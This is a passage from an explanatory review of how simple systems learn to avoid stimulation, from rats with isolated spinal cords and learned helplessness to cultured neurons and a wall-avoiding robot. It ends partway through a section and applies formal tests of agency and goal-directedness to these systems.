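A master rat might learn because lifting its leg ends the shock or because lowering it starts one. Grau and colleagues tested these explanations by delaying either the start or the end of the shock by 100 milliseconds. Delaying the start disrupted learning, while delaying the end had no effect. They therefore classify the result as punishment and reject the label "escape learning".

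The rats learned just as well when the shock outlasted the lift by a tenth of a second. This makes the spinal cord an awkward example of learning by stimulation avoidance, because in the worked example of the timing rule, an act grows stronger when the stimulus stops at once, before another pulse can undo the gain.

Grau and colleagues propose a mechanism much closer to that of Porr and Wörgötter's robot. Sensors in the leg signal its position as it sinks. In the master rat, shock always begins at about the same position, so the signal for that position regularly comes just before a shock that makes the leg lift. After enough pairings, the signal alone triggers a lift, and the leg slows or stops before it reaches the solution. In the yoked rat, the shock arrives at a different position each time, so no single position reliably precedes it.

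On this account, the shock both prompts the learning and determines which response is learned. Grau and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't use the same shock to train either a lift or an extension, or use many different outcomes to train the same lift. They therefore don't call the learned lift operant behaviour, a term they reserve for actions that experimenters can shape more freely. The apparatus sets how high the leg must be to avoid the shock, but the reflex determines that the learned response is a lift.

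### How can the absence of a shock reinforce anything?

An intact animal can learn to prevent a shock. A rat in a box hears a tone and, ten seconds later, gets a shock through the floor. If it runs to the other side during the tone, the shock doesn't come. The puzzle is what reinforces the running, since the rat gets no shock on a successful trial, but it gets no shock at most other moments either.

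Mowrer, whose rats pressed a pedal to stop a shock, proposed an answer in the 1940s that became known as two-process theory. The animal first learns to fear the tone, because the shock follows it. Running then ends the tone and reduces the fear, which reinforces the running. The theory therefore explains the running as an escape from fear, without relying on the absence of the shock.

The theory predicts that once an animal successfully avoids the shocks, its fear of the tone should fade, because the tone is no longer followed by a shock, and its running should fade too. Richard Solomon and colleagues found that dogs trained with intense shocks went on jumping for hundreds of trials after the shocks had ended. In 1963, Leon Kamin and colleagues measured rats' fear by how much the tone interrupted their lever-pressing for food. Fear was lower after 27 successful avoidances in a row than after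 nine, but the rats were still avoiding.

Porr and Wörgötter's learning rule suggests another reason why avoidance persists. Once their robot turns early enough to prevent the collision signal, the connection stops changing. The robot can then keep turning without reinforcement from the missing collision, as long as nothing weakens the connection. A similar rule in an animal would sustain avoidance without fear or relief, but the animal would still need an early signal to trigger the action.

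In 1953, Murray Sidman showed that rats could avoid shocks without any external signal. In his procedure, shocks come every few seconds unless the rat presses a lever, and each press postpones the next shock by a fixed time, such as 20 seconds. Defenders of two-process theory replied that the rat could use its sense of time as the signal. Fear would grow as the end of the 20 seconds approached, and pressing the lever would bring relief by restarting the interval.

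Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline made this reply much harder to defend in 1966 by removing the fixed delay. In one version, the rat faced a 30% chance of a shock every two seconds. A press reduced the chance to 10% until the next shock, when it returned to 30%. A rat that never pressed would get nine shocks a minute on average, and one that always pressed immediately after a shock would get three. A shock could still arrive within two seconds of a press, but the rats learned to press. Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that reducing the frequency of shocks is enough to reinforce an action.

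Later results suggest that frequency isn't the whole explanation. Behaviorist Book Club's *Negative reinforcement without shock reduction* summarises a 1970 experiment by Hineline in which rats pressed a lever that delayed shocks without making them less frequent. Behaviorist Book Club's *Negative reinforcement with shock-frequency increase* describes a 1976 study by Gardner and a colleague in which rats kept pressing even though each press postponed the next shock for a few seconds but increased the total number.

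So even intact rats don't simply minimise the stimulation they receive. The timing rule can also strengthen an act that stops a weak stimulus but soon brings on a stronger one. However, the rule works over tens of milliseconds, whereas the rats responded to delays of several seconds.

### Two tests of goal-directed action

Rats that have learned to avoid shocks by pressing a lever may press because they expect it to prevent the shocks, or only because the situation has come to trigger the press. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities with tests they first developed for actions that produce food.

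In outcome devaluation, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Experimenters then remove the lever and make the rat ill after it eats the food, so that the rat no longer wants the food. When they return the lever, pressing it produces nothing, so the rat can't learn afresh that pressing now brings something unpleasant. If the rat presses less from the start, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with the food's new value. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found that rats did press less. Adams also found that rats with much more training kept pressing as before, which is characteristic of a habit.

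The other test degrades the link between act and outcome. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, distinguish contiguity, which depends only on how often the outcome follows the act, from contingency, which also depends on how often the outcome occurs without the act. Experimenters can leave contiguity unchanged and destroy contingency by giving the rat just as much food when it doesn't press. An animal that acts because its action makes a difference should then stop.

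Both tests are harder to apply to avoidance. Switching off the shocks makes their probability zero whether or not the animal responds, but an animal that always responds can't discover this. The persistence of Solomon's dogs is therefore poor evidence of a habit. A fairer test delivers shocks at the same rate whatever the animal does. When Herrnstein and Hineline did this, their rats stopped pressing, but only after a long time. The delay doesn't prove that pressing was a habit either, since the shocks came at random and a change in their frequency takes many presses to detect.

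In 2014, Fernando and colleagues published two sets of devaluation experiments on rats that pressed a lever to avoid shocks. Each press also produced a brief safety signal, a stimulus that marked a period without shocks. In one set, the researchers gave the rats shocks together with morphine, away from the lever, to make the shocks less unpleasant. The rats later pressed less, even in a test without shocks, so their pressing depended on the shock's current value. Goal-directed avoidance should show this dependence, but the morphine might also have reduced the rats' general fear of the box.

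The other set of experiments, *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, changed the value of the safety signal instead. Rats that had experienced the signal with morphine pressed more than the comparison group when pressing produced the signal. They did not press more in a test without it, although they already knew its new value and should have pressed more if they were pressing to get it. The signal seems to have reinforced pressing as a habit. The same action can thus depend on the value of one of its consequences but not another.

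People can also show both patterns. In another 2014 study, Claire Gillan and colleagues taught volunteers to press one pedal to avoid a shock to the left wrist and another to avoid a shock to the right. They then disconnected the electrode on one wrist in plain view. After brief training, people with and without obsessive-compulsive disorder were about equally good at not pressing the pedal they no longer needed. After long training, those with the disorder kept pressing it more often than those without. This looks like a habit, but pressing a pedal takes almost no effort, and a person who doesn't quite trust the disconnected electrode has a reason to keep doing it.

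### Learned helplessness and input suppression

Learned helplessness is a failure to learn to escape after exposure to uncontrollable shock. Baratta and colleagues recount that graduate students in Solomon's laboratory discovered it by accident. Dogs that had received 64 pairings of a tone and a shock later failed to escape shock in a different box, although they only had to jump over a low barrier.

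In 1967, Seligman and Maier compared three groups of dogs. The first could end each shock by pressing a panel, the second received the same shocks but could not control them, and the third received none. Only the second group, the yoked dogs, had trouble learning to escape shocks in a new box. Earlier experience with escapable shock protected dogs from this effect. Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that shocks were equally likely to end whatever they did, and that the dogs expected this to remain true.

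Baratta and colleagues now think this explanation was backwards. In rats, prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. Damaging this nucleus prevents helplessness, and activating those neurons with drugs produces it without any shocks. Passivity is therefore the default result of prolonged shock. When an animal can end the shock, circuits in its medial prefrontal cortex detect this and inhibit the serotonin neurons. The animal learns that it has control. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) reviews evidence for a similar pattern and connects it with depression.

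Uncontrollable shock impaired learning in much the same way in the rats with isolated spinal cords, which received no input from the prefrontal cortex. Six minutes of intermittent shock blocked learning for up to 48 hours, although the current was on for only about 14 seconds in total (about 180 shocks of 80 milliseconds each). Shocks to the tail had the same effect as shocks to a leg. Earlier training with controllable shock prevented the impairment, and none of these effects requires a belief about the future.

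Lack of control isn't enough to cause the spinal impairment, though. The harmful shocks came at irregular intervals of 0.2 to 3.8 seconds. Lee, Huang and Grau (2016), in *Learning about Time within the Spinal Cord II*, report that shocks at regular intervals leave the cord able to learn, even though the rat can't control those either.

Masumori and colleagues' cultures also responded less when stimulated in an open loop, where they couldn't stop the stimulus. The revised account of helplessness resembles the timing rule's account of input suppression in that stimulation causes the decline by default, and control prevents it.

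Input suppression weakens the response to the stimulus itself, whereas helpless animals still react to shock and often show more fear than usual. Rats with isolated cords became more sensitive to touch after uncontrollable shock and lifted the shocked leg more often than either of the other groups, but they could no longer learn from the consequences. The headless cockroaches may be closer to the cultures, since Willner thought their impairment was probably a form of habituation.

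The two effects also differ in how far they spread. Input suppression, as the timing rule explains it, affects only the connections from the uncontrollable input. Helplessness carries over to a new box and a new action, and the spinal impairment carries over from the tail to a leg. Experimenters could test whether the effect spreads in cultures by stimulating one input in an open loop, then training the culture to stop a stimulus at a different input. The culture should learn normally if only the first input's connections have weakened, and poorly if it has developed something like helplessness.

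### Applying the tests to a network

Devaluation is hard to apply to a robot that only reacts once a wall is stimulating it. Experimenters could expose the network to uncontrollable stimulation until the sensors hardly affected it, and the robot would then avoid walls less. But this exposure would weaken the same connections that normally trigger the turn, so the result wouldn't show that the network had any knowledge of what turning achieves.

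A fair test needs a warning signal. The network would first learn to act on the signal to prevent a later stimulus. Experimenters would then disconnect the network from its motors and devalue the stimulus separately, until it had no effect. Finally, they would present only the warning signal, with all connections fixed. A goal-directed network should respond less to the signal from the first trial.

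Porr and Wörgötter's learner would fail this test. When only the early signal is present, the learner's output depends on that signal and its weight, $\rho_1$. Experimenters could devalue the late signal completely by setting its weight, $\rho_0$, to zero, and the response to the early signal would stay the same, so the learner has a habit by this standard. A network with many internal connections could do better if the early signal activated the neurons that normally respond to the late signal, and the action depended on their activity. The network would then contain something that represents the outcome.

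For the contingency test, experimenters would let a network learn to stop a stimulus and then make the stimulus stop at random moments, regardless of what the network did. The timing rule predicts that the outcome will depend on how often the stimulus stops. In the worked example, a connection grows if the stimulus stops after more than about 13% of output spikes. The now useless response would therefore slowly disappear if the stimulus had a 5% chance of stopping after any pulse, but grow stronger if the chance were 20%. The rule responds to contiguity but can't detect contingency, because it has no term for how often the stimulus stops when the output neuron stays silent.

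Sinapayen, Masumori and their colleagues compared closed-loop training with separate open-loop runs, which doesn't test what happens when the link is broken after a network has learned. Di Paolo came closer to testing this when he swapped his robot's light sensors, which changed the consequences of an action the robot was already using, but any recovery was slow.

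## Formal tests of agency applied to stimulus-avoiding systems

Psychologists developed outcome devaluation for animals that want food or fear shocks, and it is awkward to apply to a small network. Computer scientists have proposed tests for anything with inputs and outputs. Many of these tests build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett thought this was justified whenever it helped with prediction.

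A simplified version of the wall-avoiding robot makes the tests easier to compare. Each time the robot nears a wall, the wall is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the robot makes one turn. After training, it turns away from the wall 80% of the time. (The 80% is invented, because Sinapayen and colleagues did not report turns separately for each side.)

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare descriptions of a system as a device, which is a rule giving the chance of each output for each input, with descriptions of it as an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ the average for the agent descriptions. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

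$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

For the robot, suppose the only goal we consider is avoiding walls, and the agent turns the wrong way at some unknown rate. If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, a sequence of $n$ approaches with $k$ turns away has the probability

$$M_g = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

A device has one unknown chance of turning right when the wall is on the left, and another when it is on the right. The probability of the observed turns if the robot is a device, $M_d$, is therefore the product of two terms, one for each side. If the robot meets five walls on each side and turns away from four of them, then $M_g = 1/495$ and $M_d = 1/900$, and the probability that it is an agent is 65%.

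| What the robot does at ten walls | $M_g$ | $M_d$ | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns away from four in five on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 65% |
| Always turns away | 1/11 | 1/36 | 77% |
| Always turns right | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 1% |
| Turns towards four in five on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 65% |

The goal explanation does better in the first two rows because it has only one unknown number, the error rate, while the device explanation has two. A robot that always turns right can also free itself from walls, and the calculation correctly classifies it as a device. But in the last row, a robot that seeks walls looks just as much like an agent avoiding them, with an error rate of 80%. We could fix this by allowing only error rates below one half.

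The table leaves out an important device, the reflex "turn away from the active sensor" with an unknown error rate. Its predictions are exactly the same as those of the goal of avoiding walls, so more data can't separate the two. The answer then depends on how probable we thought each description was at the start. In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues weight each description by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, which favours simple descriptions. If the reflex takes 10 bits and the goal 13, the reflex remains eight times as probable however long we watch.

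Dennett treated the thermostat as a borderline case because the rule "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can also play well just by reacting to the board, but a list of its weights is far longer than "it wants to win at Go". A goal can therefore be the better description of a purely reactive system if the task is complicated enough. Wall avoidance is closer to the thermostat case, because a rule for turning away from walls is about as simple as the goal of avoiding them.

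Orseau and colleagues also tested a triangle that moved on a grid and turned whenever it faced a wall. The device descriptions gave its path a probability about a hundred billion times higher than the agent descriptions did. (Another figure in their results implies a ratio of about 30 million, which leads to the same conclusion.) However, the only goals they considered were reaching one of four coloured balloons, so the result shows that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. Adding "avoid walls" as a goal might not have helped much. In open space all four moves satisfy that goal, so an agent description would give each a probability of one quarter, while a device description can learn that the triangle goes straight on.

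The final probability also only compares the two kinds of description with each other. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92% chance that it was a device, even though both kinds of description predicted the path slightly worse than giving each of the four moves an equal chance.

### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with chance instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts by giving each action a utility. For the robot, turning away from the wall is worth $U = 1$ and turning towards it $U = -1$. The next step is to predict behaviour from the goal while assuming as little else as possible, which gives

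$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d')}}$$

Here $d$ is a turn and $\beta$ sets how reliably the system pursues the goal. At $\beta = 0$ the turns are random, and as $\beta$ grows the robot almost always turns away. We choose the $\beta$ that best predicts the observed turns, in this case $\ln 2$, which gives an 80% chance of turning away. The score is the average log probability of these predictions, minus that of a coin toss:

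$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + \ln 2 \approx 0.19 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A robot that turned at random would score 0 nats, and one that always turned away would score 0.69. If training raised the robot's success from 50% to 80%, its score would rise from 0 to 0.19 nats.

A hard-wired reflex that turns away from walls 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the calculation uses only behaviour. A robot that turns towards walls 80% of the time gets the same score. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance at the goal.

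The measure distinguishes closed loops from open ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. A yoked robot, whose turns do not affect its stimulation, would therefore score zero for reducing it, even if it made the same turns as the robot that controls the stimulation.

Scores are also lower for easy goals. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to three, the score for the best possible behaviour fell from 37.8 to 16.8 nats, because more behaviours would have succeeded. The wall-avoiding robot would be out of range of the walls about 78% of the time if its position were random, so finding it in the open is weak evidence of a goal, and its turns near walls are much more informative.

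The result also depends on which variables we measure. A robot that always turns right scores 0 for avoiding walls but 0.69 for turning right. A more serious problem is that the robot's turns affect its stimulation only by changing its distance from the wall. A theorem about such intermediate steps implies that the highest score for any goal about stimulation cannot exceed the highest score for a goal about distance. Reducing stimulation is the better candidate for the network's own goal, but researchers would have to change the original arena to show with this measure that the network reduces stimulation instead of avoiding walls.

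### Reversing the outputs

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions from inputs) if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right would start going left if the cheese moved and the mouse had a chance to learn this.

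Experimenters could train the robot's network and then swap its motor connections, so that the neurons that used to turn it left now turn it right. They would let learning continue and count how often the robot turns away from walls. For comparison, they would make the same swap in a trained copy that could no longer learn. That copy would turn into the wall 80% of the time indefinitely, and so would a hard-wired reflex.

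A plastic network might relearn, but the timing rule doesn't guarantee it. In the earlier worked example, a connection at its ceiling of 20 loses 0.115 each time the output neuron fires and the stimulus continues, so the old response would take about 174 failures to disappear. A connection for the new response could grow from 2.5 to the ceiling in 23 successes, if noise produced that response often enough. But the original robot's rule had equal strengthening and weakening halves, so a spike midway between two pulses that failed to stop the stimulus would leave the connection unchanged. A network with that rule could keep its old response and fail the test despite being plastic.

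The reversal has to require a new action. If Masumori and colleagues had reversed their virtual robot task so that the stimulus stopped when the output neurons did not fire, a culture could have succeeded by input suppression alone. Swapping two groups of output neurons avoids this problem.

A learner can also adapt in the wrong direction. If experimenters reversed the motors of Porr and Wörgötter's robot, its policy would change because its actions had a different effect, but it would not get better at avoiding collisions.

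Kenton and colleagues add checks to find out what a system adapts for. Experimenters could make the stimulation independent of the walls, then change how the robot's turns affect its distance from them. If the network no longer adapts, distance mattered only as a means of changing the stimulation. This check could distinguish the two goals, which the measure based on chance could not do.

Their other check is harder for the network to pass. It disconnects the turns from their effects, for example by having the experimenters carry the robot around the arena. An agent that can't affect its stimulation has no reason to respond to a change in how distance produces stimulation. But the timing rule still operates, so if the experimenters make the sensors more sensitive, the extra pulses may weaken the input connections and change the policy, even though no policy would affect the stimulation.

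Taken strictly, this test disqualifies a network that shows input suppression, because the network changes its policy even when it has nothing to gain. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't do this, and their proof that the method identifies agents correctly depends on that assumption. A graded version would be fairer to simple learners. It would compare how much a network adapts when it can control its stimulation with how much it adapts when it can't, which is what a yoked control measures.

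### The network or the process that shaped it?

A thermostat on its own fails the reversal test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they count a reinforcement learning system as an agent during training, but generally not the fixed policy that training produces.

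On this view, a reflex shaped by evolution isn't an agent, but the reflex and the evolutionary process together may be. The organoids that balanced a pole are a mixed case, because an outside algorithm chose the training bursts. If experimenters reversed the force on the cart and the organoid recovered, the recovery might be due to the algorithm and the tissue together. In the wall-avoiding robot, the timing rule that shapes the policy is part of the network. If that network relearned after a reversal, we would have less reason to attribute the adaptation to an outside designer.

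In this answer, the connection weights are part of the policy. We could instead treat them as memory. The timing rule and the neuron equations would then form a fixed policy that determines each turn from the current input and everything stored so far. That policy does not change after a reversal, so the network would no longer count as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues raise this objection in a general form. They show that the method of Kenton and colleagues identifies an agent in one description of a mouse but not in another, although the two descriptions are essentially the same causal model.

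### Reading beliefs and goals into physical states

Another approach is to test whether we can treat a system's internal states as beliefs without contradiction. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) uses an interpretation map, which assigns each physical state a set of probabilities about something hidden in the outside world. The map is consistent if, whenever an input changes the state, the new probabilities are those Bayes' rule would give.

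Suppose the robot has a counter that goes up by one at every moment with a pulse and down by one at every moment without one, and that the chance of a pulse at each moment is 80% near a wall and 20% elsewhere. We can then interpret a count of $k$ as odds of $4^k$ to 1 that a wall is near, because by Bayes' rule each pulse multiplies the odds by four and each moment without one divides them by four.

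But if we assume chances of 90% and 10%, odds of $9^k$ work just as well, and nothing in the counter shows which is correct. Neither model has to match the real arena, because Virgo and colleagues require beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true. The interpretation fails if the counter has a maximum of 20, like the weights in the simulated networks, because another pulse at the maximum should raise the odds but can't change the state. Their definition requires exact updating, so a network that only approximates Bayes' rule doesn't qualify.

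Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals by using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), problems in which an agent must choose the actions that bring the most reward over time while the true state is hidden. A system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if its beliefs are consistent and each action is the best one given those beliefs. The rewards exist only in the interpretation and the system never receives them, so the definition is well suited to learners without an explicit goal.

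Biehl and Virgo's definition also covers simple reflexes. A device can have two states, one for each sensor, and always turn away from the sensor that was active last. We can interpret each state as certainty that the wall is on that side, and assign a reward for turning away. Under this interpretation, the device acts optimally on consistent beliefs. The definition applies whether the device learned the response or someone wired it in, because it doesn't consider how the device was made.

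McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs, so being able to interpret a system this way rules out little about its behaviour. For example, we can say that the system believes any other action would permanently destroy its chance of success. They present this as a challenge to tests like the one by Orseau and colleagues. Preferring simple descriptions partly answers the challenge, since a goal that lists every action is at least as long as the behaviour it explains.

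The robot that turns away from walls 80% of the time is harder to interpret than one that always does. If a system turns at random and its behaviour is still optimal, both turns must be equally good for its goal, so the goal can't simply be to avoid walls. However, McGregor and colleagues allow for systems with limited abilities, such as those without memory, for which a random policy can sometimes be the best available.

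Recent work continues to stress the observer's role. Conant and Ashby had argued that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) revisits this result and shows that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having a model, though the model may be trivial. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any judgement of agency depends on prior choices, including where to draw the system's boundary and which goals to take seriously.

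The tests are still useful despite these arguments. Once researchers have fixed the boundary, the variables and the goals, whether a robot turns away from walls after a reversal is a factual question. They should make these choices before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose ones that let almost any system pass.

### Newer measures and missing data

Most of the newer measures are for language models, but some would be useful here. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and full use scores 1. The wall-avoiding robot still spends about 40% of its time near walls, possibly because its network can't handle corners. If so, it could score close to 1 despite its mediocre results. Researchers would first have to measure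 the network's abilities at straight walls and in corners separately.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the share of optimal moves on a grid fell steadily as the agent's distance from its goal increased to about 20 steps. Breaking down the robot's performance by wall angle and sensor could similarly show where its avoidance fails. None of these measures has settled what a goal is. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree, with thermostats, chess engines and people at different points, and precise definitions of goals and beliefs are still being researched.

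Of the systems in the earlier experiments, several have faced something like the reversal test:

| System | What researchers changed | Did it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby's homeostat | Reversed a connection | Yes, by trying random settings |
| Di Paolo's light-seeking robot | Swapped its left and right sensors | About half of the stable networks recovered, perhaps by using only one sensor |
| Headless cockroaches | Shocked a raised leg instead of a lowered one | Yes, though a reflex may have helped |
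| Rats with isolated spinal cords | Made the shocks independent of the leg | Yes, but shock could train only a lift |
| Cultures playing *Pong* | Changed what followed a hit or a miss | Yes, but without a yoked control |

The homeostat passes most clearly, which conflicts with the view that agency requires more than a random search with a stopping rule. The cockroaches come next, because separate groups learned opposite responses. For the rats and the *Pong* cultures, the evidence shows that consequences affected behaviour, but not that the system could replace one successful action with its opposite.

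To score the wall-avoiding robot on the two tests that use only behaviour, researchers would need the turn counts that would also show whether it steers. They could then reverse the motors and keep counting, using a comparison with a yoked network to show how much of any change came from control. Halfway through a session with the *Pong* cultures, they could similarly swap the regions that move the paddle up with those that move it down. The session would have to be long enough for the cultures to relearn, since they seemed to lose their improvement between sessions.

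## Whose goal is it? Arguments for and against agency

Reversing a robot's motors can show whether its network adapts, but not whether the goal it adapts towards is its own. The main reason to attribute that goal to the experimenters is that they can change it without altering the network.

### Rewiring the robot

If experimenters rewired the wall-avoiding robot to receive constant stimulation in open space and none near walls, the same network should learn to stay near walls. The experimenters would have reversed the behaviour by changing only the wiring, so the goal seems to be theirs.

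This exact experiment would be less decisive than it sounds. In the middle of the arena, a turn can't stop the stimulus until the robot has driven about 420 pixels, which is too late for the timing rule. The robot might end up at a wall even if its network couldn't learn, because stimulation would keep it turning in the open, but near a wall it would turn only when noise made an output neuron fire.

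The argument works better for tasks in which actions have an immediate effect. When Masumori and colleagues trained cultures to turn a virtual robot, they chose the ten neurons whose firing turned it. If they had chosen ten different neurons, the same culture should have learned a different response.

### Three replies

One reply is that the agent includes the robot's body and its feedback loop with the surroundings. On this view, rewiring replaces one agent with another, so we should expect their goals to differ. Masumori and colleagues draw the boundary this way, extending a network's "self" through its body into the environment.

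But a boundary that includes the wiring also includes the experimenters' choices, so this reply needs an independent reason for drawing the boundary there. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that a process belongs to a system if it depends on at least one other process in the system, supports at least one other, and would run down without them. An animal's nerves meet these conditions because they help to feed the body that keeps them alive. The robot's wires would stay as they are if the network stopped running, so they count as part of the network's surroundings, like the walls.

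Another reply is that evolution wires animals too. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, accepts that human purposes also come from an outside process, because natural selection shaped us to help our genes survive. He describes a machine built to detect US quarters. If someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin triggers it equally well, the same internal state now counts as detecting the local coin, and responding to a US quarter counts as an error. If our goals can be our own despite their origin, then someone else wiring the robot isn't enough to show that its goals aren't its own.

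This reply defeats any argument that relies only on where the wiring came from. But bad wiring has different consequences for an evolved animal than for the experimenters' robot. An animal whose nerves drove it into fires would probably die before leaving many descendants. The robot has nothing at stake, because it keeps running whether its wiring is good or bad.

The best reply is that the goal never changed, because the network ends up with less stimulation in both arenas and avoids or seeks walls only as a means to that. This places the goal in the learning rule, so rewiring the sensors can't change it. Experimenters could still reverse the goal by reversing the rule. Someone also wrote the rule in a simulation, though not in living neurons.

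However, the network doesn't reliably reduce its stimulation. The timing rule can strengthen an act that stops a weak stimulus but soon brings on a much stronger one. This would be a mistake if the network's goal were less stimulation, but every connection has changed exactly as the rule requires, so the only error is in our description of the goal. Living neurons may not have this goal either, since cultures that received silence after a miss in *Pong* did not learn to miss.

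### Explanations without goals

The trained network may have only a learned reflex. Sinapayen and colleagues classify their networks on Dennett's scale, in which "Darwinian" creatures have hard-wired reactions, "Skinnerian" creatures learn their reactions during their lives, and "Popperian" creatures can predict the effects of their actions. They classify the wall-avoiding network as Skinnerian. To count as Popperian, it would have to generate information about an input before the input arrived.

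"Reflex" describes each response well, but not how the network acquired it. In the three-neuron network, the connection that produces the response grew stronger because the response stopped the stimulus.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed how little wiring it takes to make people talk about motives. His "vehicles" are simple carts whose sensors control their wheels directly. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, use a version with two light sensors and two wheels. Each wheel has a target speed of

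$$1 - 1.5 \times \text{the sensor reading}$$

Suppose a light on the left gives a reading of 0.6 on the left sensor and 0 on the right. If each sensor controls the wheel on its own side, the left wheel's target speed is 0.1 and the right wheel's is 1, so the robot turns left, towards the light. If each sensor controls the opposite wheel, the speeds swap and the robot turns away. The two robots differ only in which wheel each sensor controls, though an observer might say that one likes light and the other fears it.

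Braitenberg-style wiring like this is fixed, so it can explain a behaviour without assuming a motive, but not why a network's connections change until they produce that behaviour. In *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, Vicencio-Jimenez, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) try to explain learning without goals too. A neuron has to balance the energy it uses against the energy it takes in, or it dies. Stimulation makes neurons fire, which uses energy, and they respond locally, for example by changing the strength of their connections. If these changes happen to produce behaviour that stops the stimulation, the extra energy demand ends and the connections stabilise.

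Vicencio-Jimenez and colleagues use as their main example the cart that Tessadori and colleagues connected to cultured neurons. They argue that the pulses after each collision would keep changing the connections between the neurons until the cart stopped colliding. To an observer, the culture has learned to avoid obstacles, but each cell has only managed its own energy. They add that the wiring and the stimulation determine what the culture learns.

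This theory is close to Ashby's search, with energy as the variable that has to stay within limits. It predicts that stimulated neurons should adjust their connections more when they are short of glucose, which can be tested. But other kinds of learning would also reduce collisions, so fewer collisions are not evidence about energy. The theory also doesn't show that nervous systems lack goals, because Vicencio-Jimenez and colleagues assume this as a premise. At most, it could show that learning can be explained without goals.

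The theory also suggests that the individual cell is a better candidate for having a goal than the network. A neuron that fails to balance its energy dies, so the balance matters to the neuron itself. What is good for the animal can be bad for its cells. Vicencio-Jimenez and colleagues give the example of someone who raises an arm to protect their head, which helps the person but kills cells in the arm. They would not call the cell's energy balance a goal, but other theorists base their definition of agency on this kind of dependence for survival.

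### Three conditions for agency

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent must first distinguish itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to define the boundary. A living cell does this by continually rebuilding its parts, including the membrane that encloses them, whereas gas in a container does not because only the container holds it together.

An agent must also be the active source of its interaction with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues found this hard to define, but proposed that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. The agent doesn't have to supply the energy, since a gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of it. It is also hard to distinguish the diver from someone who falls off the cliff using statistical measures of influence, because the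 two move in almost the same way after the first instant. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother controls the interaction.

Finally, an agent must act by norms of its own, so that its actions can succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body, but they are not actions because they serve none of that person's norms. In the full definition, an agent's changes to the interaction must help maintain some of the processes that make up the agent, so a score that a designer wants to maximise is not enough.

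| System | Marks itself off? | Active source? | Norms of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | No, a computer keeps it running whatever it does | Partly, since its firing can change its input | No, it runs equally well if it fails |
| Culture in a closed loop | Each cell does, but it is unclear whether the network does | Yes, if its firing controls the stimulus | Not as researchers usually keep it |
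| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes, it rebuilds itself and its membrane | Yes, it controls its own swimming | Yes, finding food keeps it alive |

The culture is the hardest case because its cells are alive, but what they learned did nothing to keep them alive. Masumori and colleagues kept them at 37°C and replaced half of their growth medium once a week, regardless of how well they controlled the robot. Experimenters could change this by supplying glucose only when a culture kept the stimulus off. The learned response would then help keep the cells alive, and reversing it would starve them.

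Even this might not make the culture an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent has to act as a whole, and they leave open the status of a reflex that helps an animal but works independently of the rest of it. In their example of a bacterium, metabolism affects how the bacterium swims. The timing rule contains no term for glucose, so if this rule drove the culture's learning, the response would be more like a useful reflex than the bacterium's swimming.

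In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) says that agents differ from ordinary physical systems in having norms instead of laws and goals instead of equilibria. A network whose connections merely settle when stimulation stops seems to have reached an equilibrium rather than a goal.

### Habits that sustain themselves

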